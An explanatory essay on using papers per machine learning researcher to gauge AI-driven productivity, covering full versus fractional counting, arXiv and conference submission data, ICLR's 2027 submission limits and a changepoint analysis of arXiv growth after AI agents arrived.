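# Papers and output per machine learning researcher as an indicator of AI-driven productivity

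## What does output per researcher measure, and how is it counted?

Output per researcher is the number of research products a group produces over a stated period, divided by the number of people in the group. The products are usually papers, but they can also be code releases or patents. Statisticians of science have counted papers per author for about a century. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) recounts Lotka's 1926 finding that authors with n papers are roughly 1/n² as common as authors with one, which means that most authors publish very little and a few publish a great deal.

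Large language models have given the old ratio a new use. If AI tools save researchers time, each researcher should produce more, and papers are public, so anyone with a list of titles and author names can look for the effect without access to any laboratory. Other evidence is harder to come by. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that most existing data on the automation of AI research are benchmark scores, the results of AI systems on set tasks, and that these may not reflect what happens in real work. A paper count at least comes from real work. (Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of their own, including researcher headcount and how researchers spend their time. Papers per researcher is not one of them.)

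### From saved time to new knowledge

Inferring faster research from a rising ratio depends on four assumptions, any of which can be wrong: the tool saves time, researchers spend that time on research, the extra research produces extra papers, and the extra papers contain extra knowledge.

A researcher who finishes her code sooner may spend the time she saves on other work, such as a grant application. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, similarly suggest that scientists could feel more pressed without publishing more because reports, syllabi and applications may have taken up a growing share of their week. Even if she returns to research, coding may not have been what was delaying the project. Machine learning experiments need hours on scarce chips, and Chan and colleagues say that limited computing power and the difficulty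 of fitting new tools into existing work could reduce any speed-up. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, adds two more limits. One is the researcher's own attention, since somebody still has to understand what the model did. The other is the cost of the models, which Brand puts at over $1,000 a month for one person's use at the rates developers pay.

Extra research may not produce extra papers either, because it might instead make each paper longer or more thorough. Brand counted figures, tables and formal results such as theorems in about 70,000 papers and found no rise per paper. As Brand admits, these counts are weak proxies, because several tables can present one result. Other research stays inside a company or belongs to a project that won't finish for several years.

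The same step can also fail in the other direction, when the number of papers rises but the amount of research doesn't. Authors can split one study into two papers, or start posting work that they used to publish only in a journal. According to *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the yearly number of computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv grew 12.3-fold between 2010 and 2023, while formal publications in the field only doubled. The share of formally publishing authors who had a preprint rose by 25 percentage points over those years, so part of arXiv's growth came from a change in posting habits, and arXiv counts alone would overstate the growth in research.

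A plain count of papers is weakest as a measure of the knowledge produced, because it gives a landmark result and a forgettable one the same weight. *Nonlinear Journal Prestige Normalized Productivity* (2026) repeats the long-standing objection that a simple count is only a surrogate for productivity, since it reflects neither the quality of the research nor the labour involved. The usual fix is to weight papers by citations, but this has its own problems.

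The ratio can therefore stay flat during a real acceleration, or rise without one. It still has some value, but a change in it needs to be checked against more mundane explanations first, several of which come from the counting rules.

### What counts as a paper

A preprint is a paper posted publicly before peer review or without it. Most machine learning preprints go to arXiv, which Rutgers University Libraries describe as a free archive without peer review, although moderators check each submission for subject and scholarly value. Authors may post a paper there before submitting it to a journal or at the same time. Revised versions replace earlier ones under the same entry, so each paper should be counted once and dated by its first version, as Li and colleagues do.

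arXiv sorts papers into categories, and the labels can mislead. The category cs.AI (artificial intelligence) leaves out machine learning, computer vision, robotics and language, which all have categories of their own, as arXiv's *Category Taxonomy* sets out. A chart of cs.AI is therefore no chart of AI research. Li and colleagues pool eight categories to get nearer to one, among them cs.LG for machine learning and cs.CL for language.

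Conference submissions are a second source. Machine learning researchers publish mainly through large annual conferences, some of which make every submission public, including rejected ones. Li and colleagues use submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Submissions reflect researchers' effort more closely than acceptances do, because acceptances depend on how many papers the conference chooses to take. But a rejected paper can be resubmitted the next year and counted twice. Formal publications, the third source, have passed review but reach the databases late. For their long-run comparison, Li and colleagues use DBLP, a bibliography of computer science journals and conferences, but end their main series at 2023 because DBLP is still indexing later work.

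Paper counts also depend on what repositories accept. The Decoder reports that arXiv now requires proof of acceptance for computer science review articles and position papers, and will probably reject those without it. A fall in these papers on arXiv after the change would reflect the policy, whether or not researchers were writing fewer of them.

### Full and fractional counting

Most machine learning papers have several authors, and there are two common ways to assign credit. Full counting gives every author one whole paper. Fractional counting gives each author of a paper with k authors 1/k of a paper.

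Suppose two researchers each write one paper alone. The next year they again write two papers between them, but both are listed as authors on each. Under full counting, each researcher goes from one paper to two, so output per researcher doubles even though only the authorship has changed. Under fractional counting, each has one paper in the first year and two halves in the second, so output per researcher stays the same.

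Full counting can miss a real increase in output when team size changes. Suppose two researchers write two papers a year together. If each then gets an AI tool that does the other's work and writes two papers a year alone, their combined output doubles from two papers to four. Fractional counting records this as a rise from one paper per researcher to two, while full counting gives two both before and after. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) describes two possible effects on team size. AI might replace human coauthors and push people towards working alone, or it might make large collaborations easier and teams bigger. A measure that ignores team size will therefore be wrong in a direction that nobody can know beforehand.

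Fractional counting assumes that all k authors did equal work, which is rarely true, and it is sensitive to customs about who is listed as an author. Fanelli and Larivière followed 41,427 researchers who began publishing between 1900 and 1998, across all fields, through the first fifteen years of their careers. Papers per person rose in recent decades under full counting, but not after adjusting for coauthors. Fanelli and Larivière acknowledge that laboratory directors, technicians and statisticians who once went unnamed may now appear as authors. That alone would lower everyone's fraction, even if nobody did less work.

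First-author counting partly avoids this problem by crediting each paper only to the person listed first, who in most fields did the most work. Fanelli and Larivière also found no overall rise in output per researcher when they counted this way, so their result is less likely to be due to generous authorship.

Most specialists lean towards fractional counting, but Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, observe that most analyses use full counting. They argue that fractional counting is better for many purposes, partly because full counting rewards collaboration as such. Waltman (2015), in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*, records the common complaint that full counts for all countries add up to more than the number of papers in the world. Waltman also allows that the two methods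 may measure different things, with full counting capturing participation. That seems sensible, but participation is less relevant to whether AI speeds up research.

### The identity behind the ratio

The two rules fit together exactly. Call the number of papers in a year P and the number of distinct authors A. Go through the papers and count every name on every title page, repeats included, and call that total H. Mean papers per author, under full counting, is H/A. Mean authors per paper is H/P. Divide the first by the second and H cancels, which leaves P/A. Rearranged:

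papers = distinct authors × mean papers per author ÷ mean authors per paper

P/A, the number of papers divided by the number of distinct authors, is also the average fractional output per active author, where an active author is anyone with at least one paper in the period. In fractional counting, each of a paper's k authors gets 1/k of the credit, so each paper adds one unit and the total credit for the period equals P. Dividing that total by A gives the average without calculating each person's fractional count.

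In the second year of the two-researcher example, the identity gives 2 × 2 ÷ 2 = 2 papers. With real data it shows how far apart the counting rules can drift. Li and colleagues compared arXiv computer science in 2010–2012 with 2023–2025:

| Measure, per year | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per active author, full counting | 1.54 | 2.36 | +53.1% |
| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 | +80.0% |
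| Papers per active author, fractional counting | 0.58 | 0.50 | −14.9% |

The same people and papers could be reported as a roughly 50% rise in computer scientists' productivity, using the first row, or as a decline, using the last. This split is older than language models. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) mainly found that the number of authors grew faster than the number of publications, which by the identity means that fractional output fell.

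Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the growth of papers separates into parts from more authors, more papers per author and changing team size. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, splits the recent growth of mathematics preprints this way. The split does not show what caused the growth. If AI lets somebody publish who otherwise would have published nothing, the effect is counted under "more authors", and a reader who looks only at "papers per author" will miss it.

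### Whom to divide by

Active authors are the easiest denominator to get, because their names are on the papers, but this count leaves out researchers with no papers. In a hypothetical group of ten researchers, five write two solo papers each and the other five write none, so output per active author is 2. If AI then helps the other five finish one solo paper each, total output rises from ten papers to fifteen, but output per active author falls from 2 to 1.5.

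Li and colleagues found that computer science authors who published on arXiv in both 2021 and 2025 raised their mean fractional output by 41.3%, from 0.699 to 0.988 papers a year. Over the same period, the average for all active authors fell by 1.0%. The two results differ because the 2025 average for all authors included 203,928 newcomers, who averaged 0.328 papers, and only 68,081 of these continuing authors. Newcomers were new to arXiv's computer science section, but not necessarily to research. About three-quarters of those who arrived between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so much of the inflow was working researchers changing where they post.

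One way to keep newcomers from shifting the average is to follow a fixed cohort, chosen by its members' record before the period of interest. Brand did this with people who had an arXiv paper before 2020. Their yearly output rises sharply after 2022 under full counting but is roughly flat under fractional counting. This seems hard to reconcile with the 41.3% rise among Li and colleagues' continuing authors, which is also fractional, but the two groups differ. Brand's covers all of arXiv, while Li and colleagues look at computer science and require continuing authors to have published at both ends of the period. That requirement selects for more productive authors, since the 87,539 who were active in 2021 and absent in 2025 had averaged only 0.342 papers in 2021, about half the figure for those who stayed.

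A cohort's output per researcher can also rise because its members become more senior. A doctoral student in 2021 may be running a group by 2025 and be named on their students' papers, which would raise the count with or without AI. Attributing the rise to AI requires a comparison with an earlier cohort, followed for the same number of years before language models were useful.

For laboratories that publish, the number of employees is another possible denominator. A staff list includes people with no papers, which fixes the first problem. But it also includes employees who aren't researchers, and the company decides what to release. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate the number of researchers at AI companies from public sources. They also treat a falling headcount as a possible sign of automation. If a laboratory publishes as much as before with half the researchers, output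 per researcher doubles even though research has not sped up.

A more basic problem with dividing output by the number of researchers is that people are only one input, and productivity in economics relates output to inputs. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) notes that bibliometricians dispute the word "productivity" for this reason. Abramo and D'Angelo insist that a measure of productivity needs data on inputs as well as outputs, and their own indicator includes salaries. A researcher who doubles her papers by using ten times as much computing has raised output per researcher but may well have lowered output per dollar.

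Counting researchers takes care because databases list names rather than people. When two researchers share a name, a program merges them into one author who appears very productive. Fanelli and Larivière stress that this error grows as the number of researchers grows, so it creates a false upward trend in output per author. To avoid it, they studied only authors with three or more initials. When they checked 50 such names by hand, 47 each belonged to a single person. The opposite error occurs when one person publishes under two spellings and is counted as two authors, with the output split between them. In Li and colleagues' arXiv data, cleaning and matching the names reduced the number of computer science authors in 2025 by 1.4%. This is small compared with the changes at issue, but it reflects only the errors that the cleaning caught.

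Papers can also be counted twice. arXiv lets authors cross-list a paper under a second category, though its help page *Crosslisting articles* discourages more than one or two cross-listings. In January 2022 the statistics section listed 396 papers of its own and 290 cross-listings, according to arXiv's *Article statistics for 2022*. Adding up sections counts those 290 again. Calculating from Li and colleagues' totals for 2010–2025, adding computer science, mathematics and physics together overstates the number of distinct papers by about 12% and the number of distinct authors by about 22%. Counting only one category understates output per researcher, because someone who writes two papers in machine learning and two in statistics looks like a two-paper author in both.

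### Short windows turn output into authors

The length of the period can reverse the apparent answer. The arithmetic below uses no data.

If everybody in a fixed population writes an average of one solo paper a year, at random times, the chance that a person has at least one paper in a given month is 1 − e^(−1/12), or 8.0%. If everybody doubles to two papers a year, the chance becomes 1 − e^(−2/12), or 15.4%. The monthly number of papers doubles, the number of distinct authors who appear in the month grows by a factor of 1.92, and papers per active author rise from 1.04 to 1.09. Under the identity, about 94% of the logarithmic growth is counted as "more authors", even though all of it came from existing people writing more.

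A longer window shrinks the error, slowly:

| Window | Share appearing at 1 paper a year | Share appearing at 2 papers a year | Growth that looks like "more authors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 8.0% | 15.4% | 94% |
| One year | 63.2% | 86.5% | 45% |
| Five years | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 1% |

Even counting over a full year, as most studies do, wrongly attributes almost half of the growth in this toy case to new authors. The error is larger when people publish less often. If everyone goes from one paper every two years to one a year, an annual count attributes 68% of the growth to new authors.

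Real authors publish less regularly than this. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* suggests modelling a person's papers per year as such a random process, but with a rate that varies with age, activity and discipline, and it notes that people have idle periods. These variations change the percentages but not the direction of the error, because any method that drops people with no papers will count some of them as new when they publish again. Using a list of people drawn up in advance, and keeping those with no papers, avoids this error. On such a list, the monthly average in the example rises from 1/12 of a paper to 2/12, which matches the actual doubling in output.

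## What do counts of machine learning papers per author show since 2023?

Machine learning conferences readily publish how many papers they receive but seldom how many people wrote them, so anyone who wants to calculate output per researcher has to work out the number of authors themselves.

### Submissions to the main conferences

The field's three large general conferences are ICLR, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The table also includes the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) and the yearly conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which covers all of AI.

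| Papers submitted | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,122 | 10,411 | 12,345 | 15,671 | 21,575 | – |
| ICML | 5,513 | 5,630 | 6,538 | 9,473 | 12,107 | 24,661 |
| ICLR | – | – | about 4,950 | about 7,300 | 11,672 | 19,525 |
| CVPR | – | – | – | 11,532 | 13,008 | 16,092 |
| AAAI | – | – | – | – | 12,957 | nearly 26,000 |

The latest figure in each row comes from the conference's organisers. These sources are NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, the ICML (2026) fact sheet, ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 review, the CVPR (2026) programme announcement and, for AAAI, *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026). Most earlier figures come from Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, whose pages include *CVPR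 2024 Venue Overview*, *CVPR 2025 Venue Overview* and *AAAI 2025 Venue Overview*. ICML's earlier totals come from a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, which quotes the conference's email to authors for 2025. ICLR's 2025 total comes from a vendor's page, AI CERTS's *ICLR Spike Highlights Academic Saturation*, which is the weakest of these sources. No official total for NeurIPS 2026 or ICLR 2027 appears to be public as of early October 2026.

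Between the 2025 and 2026 conferences, submissions to ICML and AAAI roughly doubled, while submissions to ICLR grew by 67% and to CVPR by 24%. ICML's 2025 total excludes papers that the chairs rejected without review, so a change in what was counted may explain a little of its growth. Computer vision researchers have the same AI tools as other researchers, so a general speed-up would not easily explain why CVPR grew so much less than ICML. The tools may help less in vision, but a conference's total also depends on its deadline, its location and how many papers other conferences have just rejected.

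The count also depends on what the organisers call a submission. Jenkins and Taylor, who chaired AAAI-26's programme, report that authors registered over 30,000 abstracts and then submitted nearly 26,000 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, 2026) reports that 22,977 papers went through full review. Comparing one year's abstracts with another year's reviewed papers would show a large change even if the number of submissions had stayed the same.

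The recent growth looks less remarkable over a longer period. NeurIPS submissions rose more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020, from 1,838 to 9,467, or about 39% a year. From 2020 to 2025 they rose 2.3-fold, or about 18% a year. Annual growth was thus about twice as fast in the first period, although only the second had useful language models. Growth has picked up again, from 14% in 2022 to 38% in 2025, which is close to the 2015–2020 average. *Strengthening Subcommunities* (2022) cites increases in submissions for 2018 of 47% at ICML, 50% at NeurIPS and almost 100% at ICLR. ICLR's latest increase of 67% is smaller than its 2018 increase, but ICML's recent doubling is faster than its 2018 growth and from a much larger base.

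Conferences are named for the year they meet, but authors submit their papers months earlier. ICLR's deadline falls around the September before it meets, so submissions for ICLR 2023 closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They are a usable pre-ChatGPT baseline, and ICLR submissions have nearly quadrupled since. The deadline for AAAI-26 was in August 2025 and the one for ICML 2026 was in January 2026, so authors submitted the papers behind the biggest jumps in the table within about six months of each other.

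### Papers per author at a single conference

AAAI-26 is the only conference in the table with official counts of both papers and people. Jenkins and Taylor put the number of distinct authors at around 70,000. Dividing the nearly 26,000 papers by that number gives about 0.37 papers per author. By the identity, this is the average fractional output per author at that one deadline, not over a year, since many authors also submit to other conferences.

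Full counting would give a much higher number. If AAAI's papers had 4.75 authors each, the average that Li and colleagues found for arXiv computer science in 2023–2025, each author would appear on about 1.8 submissions on average. Higher figures for AAAI-26, of about 29,000 submissions from over 75,000 authors, have also circulated. They may date from before some authors who had registered abstracts dropped out. The ratio is almost the same with these figures, at 0.39.

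However, one year's ratio can't show a trend, and there is no official author count to match AAAI-25's 12,957 submissions. The doubling of submissions between the two conferences could mean twice as many authors, twice as many papers per author, or some combination of the two.

Outsiders can do their own count of ICLR authors because the conference attaches names to all submissions after review, including rejected ones. NeurIPS releases a rejected paper only if its authors opt in, and Paper Copilot lists only 201 rejected papers for 2024, out of 15,671 submissions. Per-author counts from NeurIPS's public records therefore cover almost only accepted papers, which can hide a rise in submissions. If a researcher used AI to double her submissions and reviewers accepted half as large a share of them, her count of accepted papers would not change.

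### The claim of 4.5 papers a year

The best-known figure for output per person in AI comes from *Position*, in which Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue that the field's conference model is unsustainable. They write in the abstract that per-author publication rates more than doubled over the past decade, to over 4.5 papers a year. That is about twelve times the AAAI-26 ratio, mostly because the two figures use different denominators.

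Chen and colleagues divided publications at leading AI conferences by the number of "effective faculties" in the field. Both numbers come from CSRankings, a public dataset of computer science professors and their papers, for 2015 to 2024. The denominator excludes doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and company researchers, who write a large share of the papers. With 21,400 AI publications in 2024, a ratio of 4.5 implies fewer than 4,800 effective faculty members, whereas a single conference later drew submissions from 70,000 people. The ratio therefore measures papers per professor, and it would rise if professors hired more students, even if no student or professor worked any faster.

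In the count of effective faculty, a professor who works in n areas counts as 1/n of a person in each. A professor with four AI papers and one systems paper therefore adds four papers to the AI numerator but only half a person to the AI denominator, which makes eight papers per effective faculty member. This split alone can change the ratio if more professors from other areas start publishing some AI work.

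The results are still useful for showing a trend over time, but not as a measure of output per author. AI publications per effective faculty member rose nearly exponentially over the whole decade, while the same ratio for theory, systems and interdisciplinary computer science stayed fairly stable. Researchers in those areas could also use ChatGPT from late 2022, so if language models had been the main cause, their ratio would probably have risen at least somewhat too. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models probably drove the surge in AI publications in 2023 and 2024, but they could just as well have done so by giving researchers something new to study as by making them more productive. The curve was also steep long before then, and ten yearly points are too few to show a modest change in the last two.

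### What arXiv metadata show

Brand's June 2026 blog analysis uses the titles, dates and author lists of essentially all arXiv papers over about two decades, up to 2025. Using full counting, he found that papers per active author grew smoothly across that period, with no real jump after late 2022. Whatever was raising the average before ChatGPT seems to have kept raising it at about the same pace.

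Brand worried that a changing mix of authors could distort the average. New authors might be only loosely attached to research, which would pull the average down, or skilled at using AI, which would push it up. He therefore looked separately at people with an arXiv paper before 2020 and at each year's new authors.

The output of the established group, the fixed cohort, rises sharply after 2022 under full counting but not under fractional counting. These researchers are on more papers, but each paper has more authors, so the two trends cancel out in the fractional count. Brand therefore attributes most of the rise in output per author since late 2022 to larger teams.

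The number of papers per newcomer shows little trend. Newcomers produce more papers each than the average author, which Brand attributes to selection, because an author enters the newcomer group by publishing. The flat average doesn't rule out an effect of AI on new authors, since help with a first paper would increase the number of newcomers.

The analysis covers all of arXiv, including physics and mathematics, so the average could hide a jump among machine learning researchers. Brand presents the results as charts and says he had limited time to define active authors carefully. The data end before 2026, so they don't include the deadline at which ICML's submissions doubled.

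### Prolific authors, newcomers and the ICLR 2027 limits

An average per author also doesn't show how unevenly authors submit. In explaining its submission policies for 2027, ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers the year before. Many of them had acceptance rates well below the conference's average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. Even so small a group could affect the totals. If ICLR 2026 had the same ratio of papers to authors as AAAI-26, it had about 53,000 authors, and 0.2% of them is about 100 people. If each submitted 21 papers, their names would be on up to 2,100 submissions, or about a tenth of the conference's total.

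Lists of the most prolific authors are poor evidence of any trend. According to Paper Copilot, the highest count for one name at CVPR was 26 papers in 2024 and 20 in 2025, and its *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* gives a maximum of 12. At AAAI-25, the top names were Wei Wang with 22 papers and Wei Chen and Yang Liu with 17 each. These three names are very common, so each total probably combines papers by several people.

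Other papers come from people without a record in the field. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author on the conference's reviewing committee. ICLR says that other venues have seen the same pattern, and that much of the recent rise in submissions comes from papers on which no author is qualified to review. ICLR received about 7,900 more papers in 2026 than in 2025, and 20% of its 2026 total is about 3,900. Papers without a committee member could therefore account for at most about half of the increase, even if there had been none in 2025. The rest came from papers with a committee member among the authors, though their co-authors may well have been new students.

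Only about 15% of these papers had a single author, so most don't fit the picture of a lone amateur working with a chatbot. Those single-author papers made up 3% of all submissions. Around 40% of the papers had authors who submitted several of this kind. Reviewers accepted them at about half the rate of papers with a committee member as an author, although ICLR calls many of them excellent.

ICLR responded with two limits in its 2027 author guidelines. A person may be an author on at most 20 submissions, and on at most one submission where no author has had a paper accepted at a listed machine learning conference or journal. A newcomer can therefore submit more than one paper with an experienced coauthor. If authors exceed either limit, the organisers reject their excess papers at random.

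The limits will make ICLR's 2027 figures hard to compare with earlier ones:

- Some papers will be missing. In 2026 about 8% of submissions, or roughly 1,600 papers, came from newcomers with several such papers, and the new rule would have barred a part of them. ICLR expected far more papers without a qualified reviewer in 2027 than in 2026, so the number it keeps out could be larger.
- Authorship may change. ICLR acknowledges that the rule gives established researchers an incentive to offer their names for papers to which they contributed nothing. If a researcher who does so is already an author on another submission, neither the number of papers nor the number of distinct authors changes, but papers per author under full counting go up.
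- Barred papers may turn up elsewhere. The International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics has its own limits for 2027, which AISTATS sets at 12 papers per author and three for people without an acceptance at four named conferences. A shift from ICLR to a venue with looser rules would look like growth there.

Researchers might also combine two thin papers into one to stay under a limit, which would lower the count and quite possibly improve the research. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that, to discourage thin papers, ICML now requires authors with several submissions on related topics to cite and discuss each one in the others, or risk having them rejected. ICML's submissions still doubled in the year the rule was introduced.

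### Rejected papers that come back

Most submissions are not accepted, and authors resubmit many of them to the next conference. ICLR 2026 rejected 8,408 papers after review and 779 without review, and authors withdrew another 5,042. NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers shortly before ICLR's deadline, so about 16,300 were not accepted. ICLR's guidelines allow authors to send a rejected paper elsewhere, changed or not. AAAI-26's rules let authors withdraw a paper from NeurIPS 2025 during review and submit it to AAAI instead. One paper can therefore count towards several conferences' submission totals within a year. Duplicates can also occur within one conference, since ICLR (2025) reported possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of a paper at once.

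If authors resubmitted 80% of rejected papers instead of half, total submissions would eventually be about 50% higher with no additional research, assuming an acceptance rate of 27%. When reviewers accept a share a of papers and authors resubmit a share r of the rejected ones, a share r(1 − a) of the papers in each round return for the next. Authors therefore submit each paper 1 / (1 − r(1 − a)) times on average, which is 1.6 times if half of the rejected papers return and 2.4 times if 80% do.

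Language models could plausibly cause that kind of change by making it easier to revise a paper for another attempt, but researchers can also resubmit without AI. Chen and colleagues found that acceptances at NeurIPS grew roughly in a straight line while rejections grew almost exponentially, which leaves a growing number of rejected papers that could be resubmitted. ICML describes a related cycle, in which unreliable reviews encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky. ICLR also mentions junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that earlier reviewers had handled badly.

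Counts from arXiv avoid this problem because a revised paper keeps its original entry. The number of new arXiv papers in computer science rose by about 73% between 2021 and 2025 (calculated from Li and colleagues' figures), while NeurIPS submissions rose by 137%. Machine learning has grown faster than the rest of computer science, so resubmission can't explain the whole difference, but conference totals probably overstate the growth in distinct papers. Measuring the overstatement would require matching titles and texts across conferences, including those of papers that were never accepted.

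### More people, larger teams or more work per person

Larger teams explain why researchers' publication lists have become longer, but not why conferences receive more submissions. They add no papers by themselves, because the identity divides by authors per paper.

That leaves more people and more work per person, and Li and colleagues' figures for arXiv computer science allow a rough division between them. Multiplying the number of authors in each group by their average fractional output gives the papers that the group accounts for:

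| Group | Authors in 2021 | Papers in 2021 | Authors in 2025 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 47,600 | 68,081 | 67,300 |
| Active in only one of the two | 87,539 | 29,900 | 203,928 | 66,900 |
| All | 155,620 | 77,500 | 272,009 | 134,200 |

The number of papers rose by about 56,700. People active in both years account for 19,700 of these, or 35%, because they wrote more. The other 65% came from turnover, as far more people arrived than left, though the arrivals wrote slightly fewer papers each than those who left.

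Both shares are approximate. Some of the 35% must reflect ordinary career progress. Part of the 65% comes from existing researchers publishing more often, because comparing two single years counts anyone who published nothing in 2021 as an arrival. Many arrivals were also experienced researchers who had previously published elsewhere, so some of the apparent growth in the number of researchers is growth in the number using arXiv. The figures cover computer scientists in general, since no equally detailed split exists for machine learning alone.

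The best estimate is therefore that most of the growth up to 2025 came from more people publishing, and perhaps a third from more work per person. AI may have contributed to either, by speeding up researchers who were already publishing or by helping others to publish. The steepest growth came later, when ICML submissions doubled in the year to January 2026. ICML's fact sheet gives the number of papers but not the number of authors, so it can't be used to calculate papers per author.

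## Did paper output rise faster once AI agents could do research tasks?

In late 2025, developers released several models that could work as AI agents, carrying out many steps by themselves, such as running code, analysing data and drafting a paper. If agents speed up research more than chatbots do, paper counts should have started to climb faster in 2026. The yearly author counts for arXiv end too early to show whether this happened, but its monthly totals extend far enough.

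The most thorough analysis of those totals is a single October 2026 preprint by Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London. Contaldi set the questions and reviewed the analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent, retrieved the data, ran the statistics, drew the figures and wrote the first draft. The underlying counts are public on arXiv, but the code is currently available only on request.

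### Searching for a change in growth

On a logarithmic scale, a count that grows by the same percentage every year forms a straight line, and a change in the growth rate shows up as a bend. Contaldi fitted a line with bends to arXiv's monthly totals from January 2010 to September 2026. In words, his model is:

log of papers in a month = starting level + growth rate × time + changes in the growth rate at each bend + calendar-month effect + weekday effect + remainder

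The calendar-month effect is a fixed amount for each month of the year, so a regular autumn rush isn't counted as faster growth. The weekday effect adjusts for the number of weekdays in a month, which ranges from 20 to 23. The trend's slope can also change at two fixed dates, April 2020 and April 2021, to account for the pandemic's surge in papers and the slump that followed.

A program then tried further bends at every possible month. An extra bend always improves the fit a little, so Contaldi compared the versions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises complexity:

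BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n

Here n is the number of months, RSS is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of parameters. A lower score is better, and by convention a drop of more than 10 is very strong evidence for the more complicated model. Errors in neighbouring months tend to be similar, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, so he also recalculated the scores as if there were about two-thirds as many months.

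Contaldi searched for the bends without using release dates and compared them with the history of AI models only afterwards. His focus on the growth rate also makes sense. The Substack writer paulgp, who disputes that the number of economics papers on arXiv is exploding, points out that paper counts were rising long before AI, so only a change in the growth rate can reveal an acceleration.

Contaldi avoided detectors, which estimate from word patterns whether someone used a language model to write a text, because their accuracy is uncertain and changes as models and writing habits change. He expects them to be least reliable for agents, which produce the analysis as well as the prose. Using calendar dates also means he doesn't have to guess when each author started using AI, but he can't tell which papers involved AI.

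### The bends in 2022 and 2026

arXiv grew by 9.0% a year between 2010 and November 2022. When Contaldi allowed one bend after the pandemic, the best position was the turn of 2022–2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, with growth of about 16% a year from then on. This looks like a ChatGPT effect, but it doesn't survive a more flexible model. With two bends, the BIC drops by another 41, and the earlier bend moves to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed. Contaldi can't separate that bend from the recovery after the pandemic slump.

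The later bend falls between December 2025 and February 2026. It stays there if he leaves out September 2026, when arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions, but the drop in BIC shrinks to 20. Adding a third bend anywhere between January 2023 and November 2025 makes the BIC worse.

The yearly totals show much the same pattern without a model. In the first nine months of 2023, submissions were 11.2% higher than a year earlier. Growth over the same months was 18.2% the next year and 16.6% the year after that, then jumped to 30.0% in 2026. Annual growth between 1997 and 2022 averaged 10.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points, so only the 2026 figure is far outside the normal range. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* puts the 2026 total for those nine months at 270,685.

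To compare fields, Contaldi fitted a steady trend to each field's paper counts from January 2022 to November 2025, extended it, and measured how far the counts for the next ten months were above or below it. He calls this gap the excess. For fields other than computer science, he excluded papers also listed under computer science so that AI research spreading into those fields would not inflate their counts.

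| Field | Trend growth per year | Excess, Dec 2025–Sep 2026 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers without a computer science listing | 8.1% | +17.1% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | +26.5% | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Statistics | 10.0% | +26.1% | 15.1% | 38.3% |
| Condensed matter physics | 5.7% | +12.3% | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| Astrophysics | 7.5% | +8.8% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
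| Computer science | 24.2% | +5.5% | 23.9% | 33.0% |
| cs.LG (machine learning) | 17.7% | +5.5% | 20.0% | 25.3% |
| cs.AI (artificial intelligence) | 46.6% | −4.9% | 40.5% | 42.7% |
| cs.CL (language) | 44.1% | −21.0% | 21.0% | 19.2% |

The last two columns compare January to September with the same months a year earlier. Until late 2025, the number of papers outside computer science grew no faster than arXiv had grown historically. Contaldi concludes that the acceleration after 2022 came entirely from computer science, mostly from a boom in research about AI, and that chatbots had no detectable effect on the number of papers elsewhere. In 2026, growth outside computer science sped up sharply.

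### Are AI agents the cause?

Contaldi thinks agents are the likely cause, because the change followed the releases of late 2025 by two to four months and was largest in fields where a researcher can do all the work at a desk. In particle physics, where theorists and experimenters share conferences and funding, growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. Within mathematics, differential geometry papers nearly tripled between September 2025 and September 2026, while papers in numerical analysis and optimisation, the most computational branches, grew by a factor of 1.6.

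Experimental papers were also 15% above their trend, about the same as theory papers, so they are a weaker control than those growth rates suggest. Contaldi discounts this because the experimental trend was noisy and almost flat, at 1.7% a year, and he calls the result on this measure inconclusive.

Peter Woit's blog offers a partial check on the theory papers. Woit first reported in *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026) that submissions in theoretical particle physics had nearly doubled. A reader then pointed out that his search might have dated papers by their latest revision, which inflates recent months because revised older papers are counted there. By original submission date, the January count rose from 544 in 2025 to 617 in 2026, or 13%, after a 9% rise the year before. These figures are compatible with a break around December, but any such break is barely visible.

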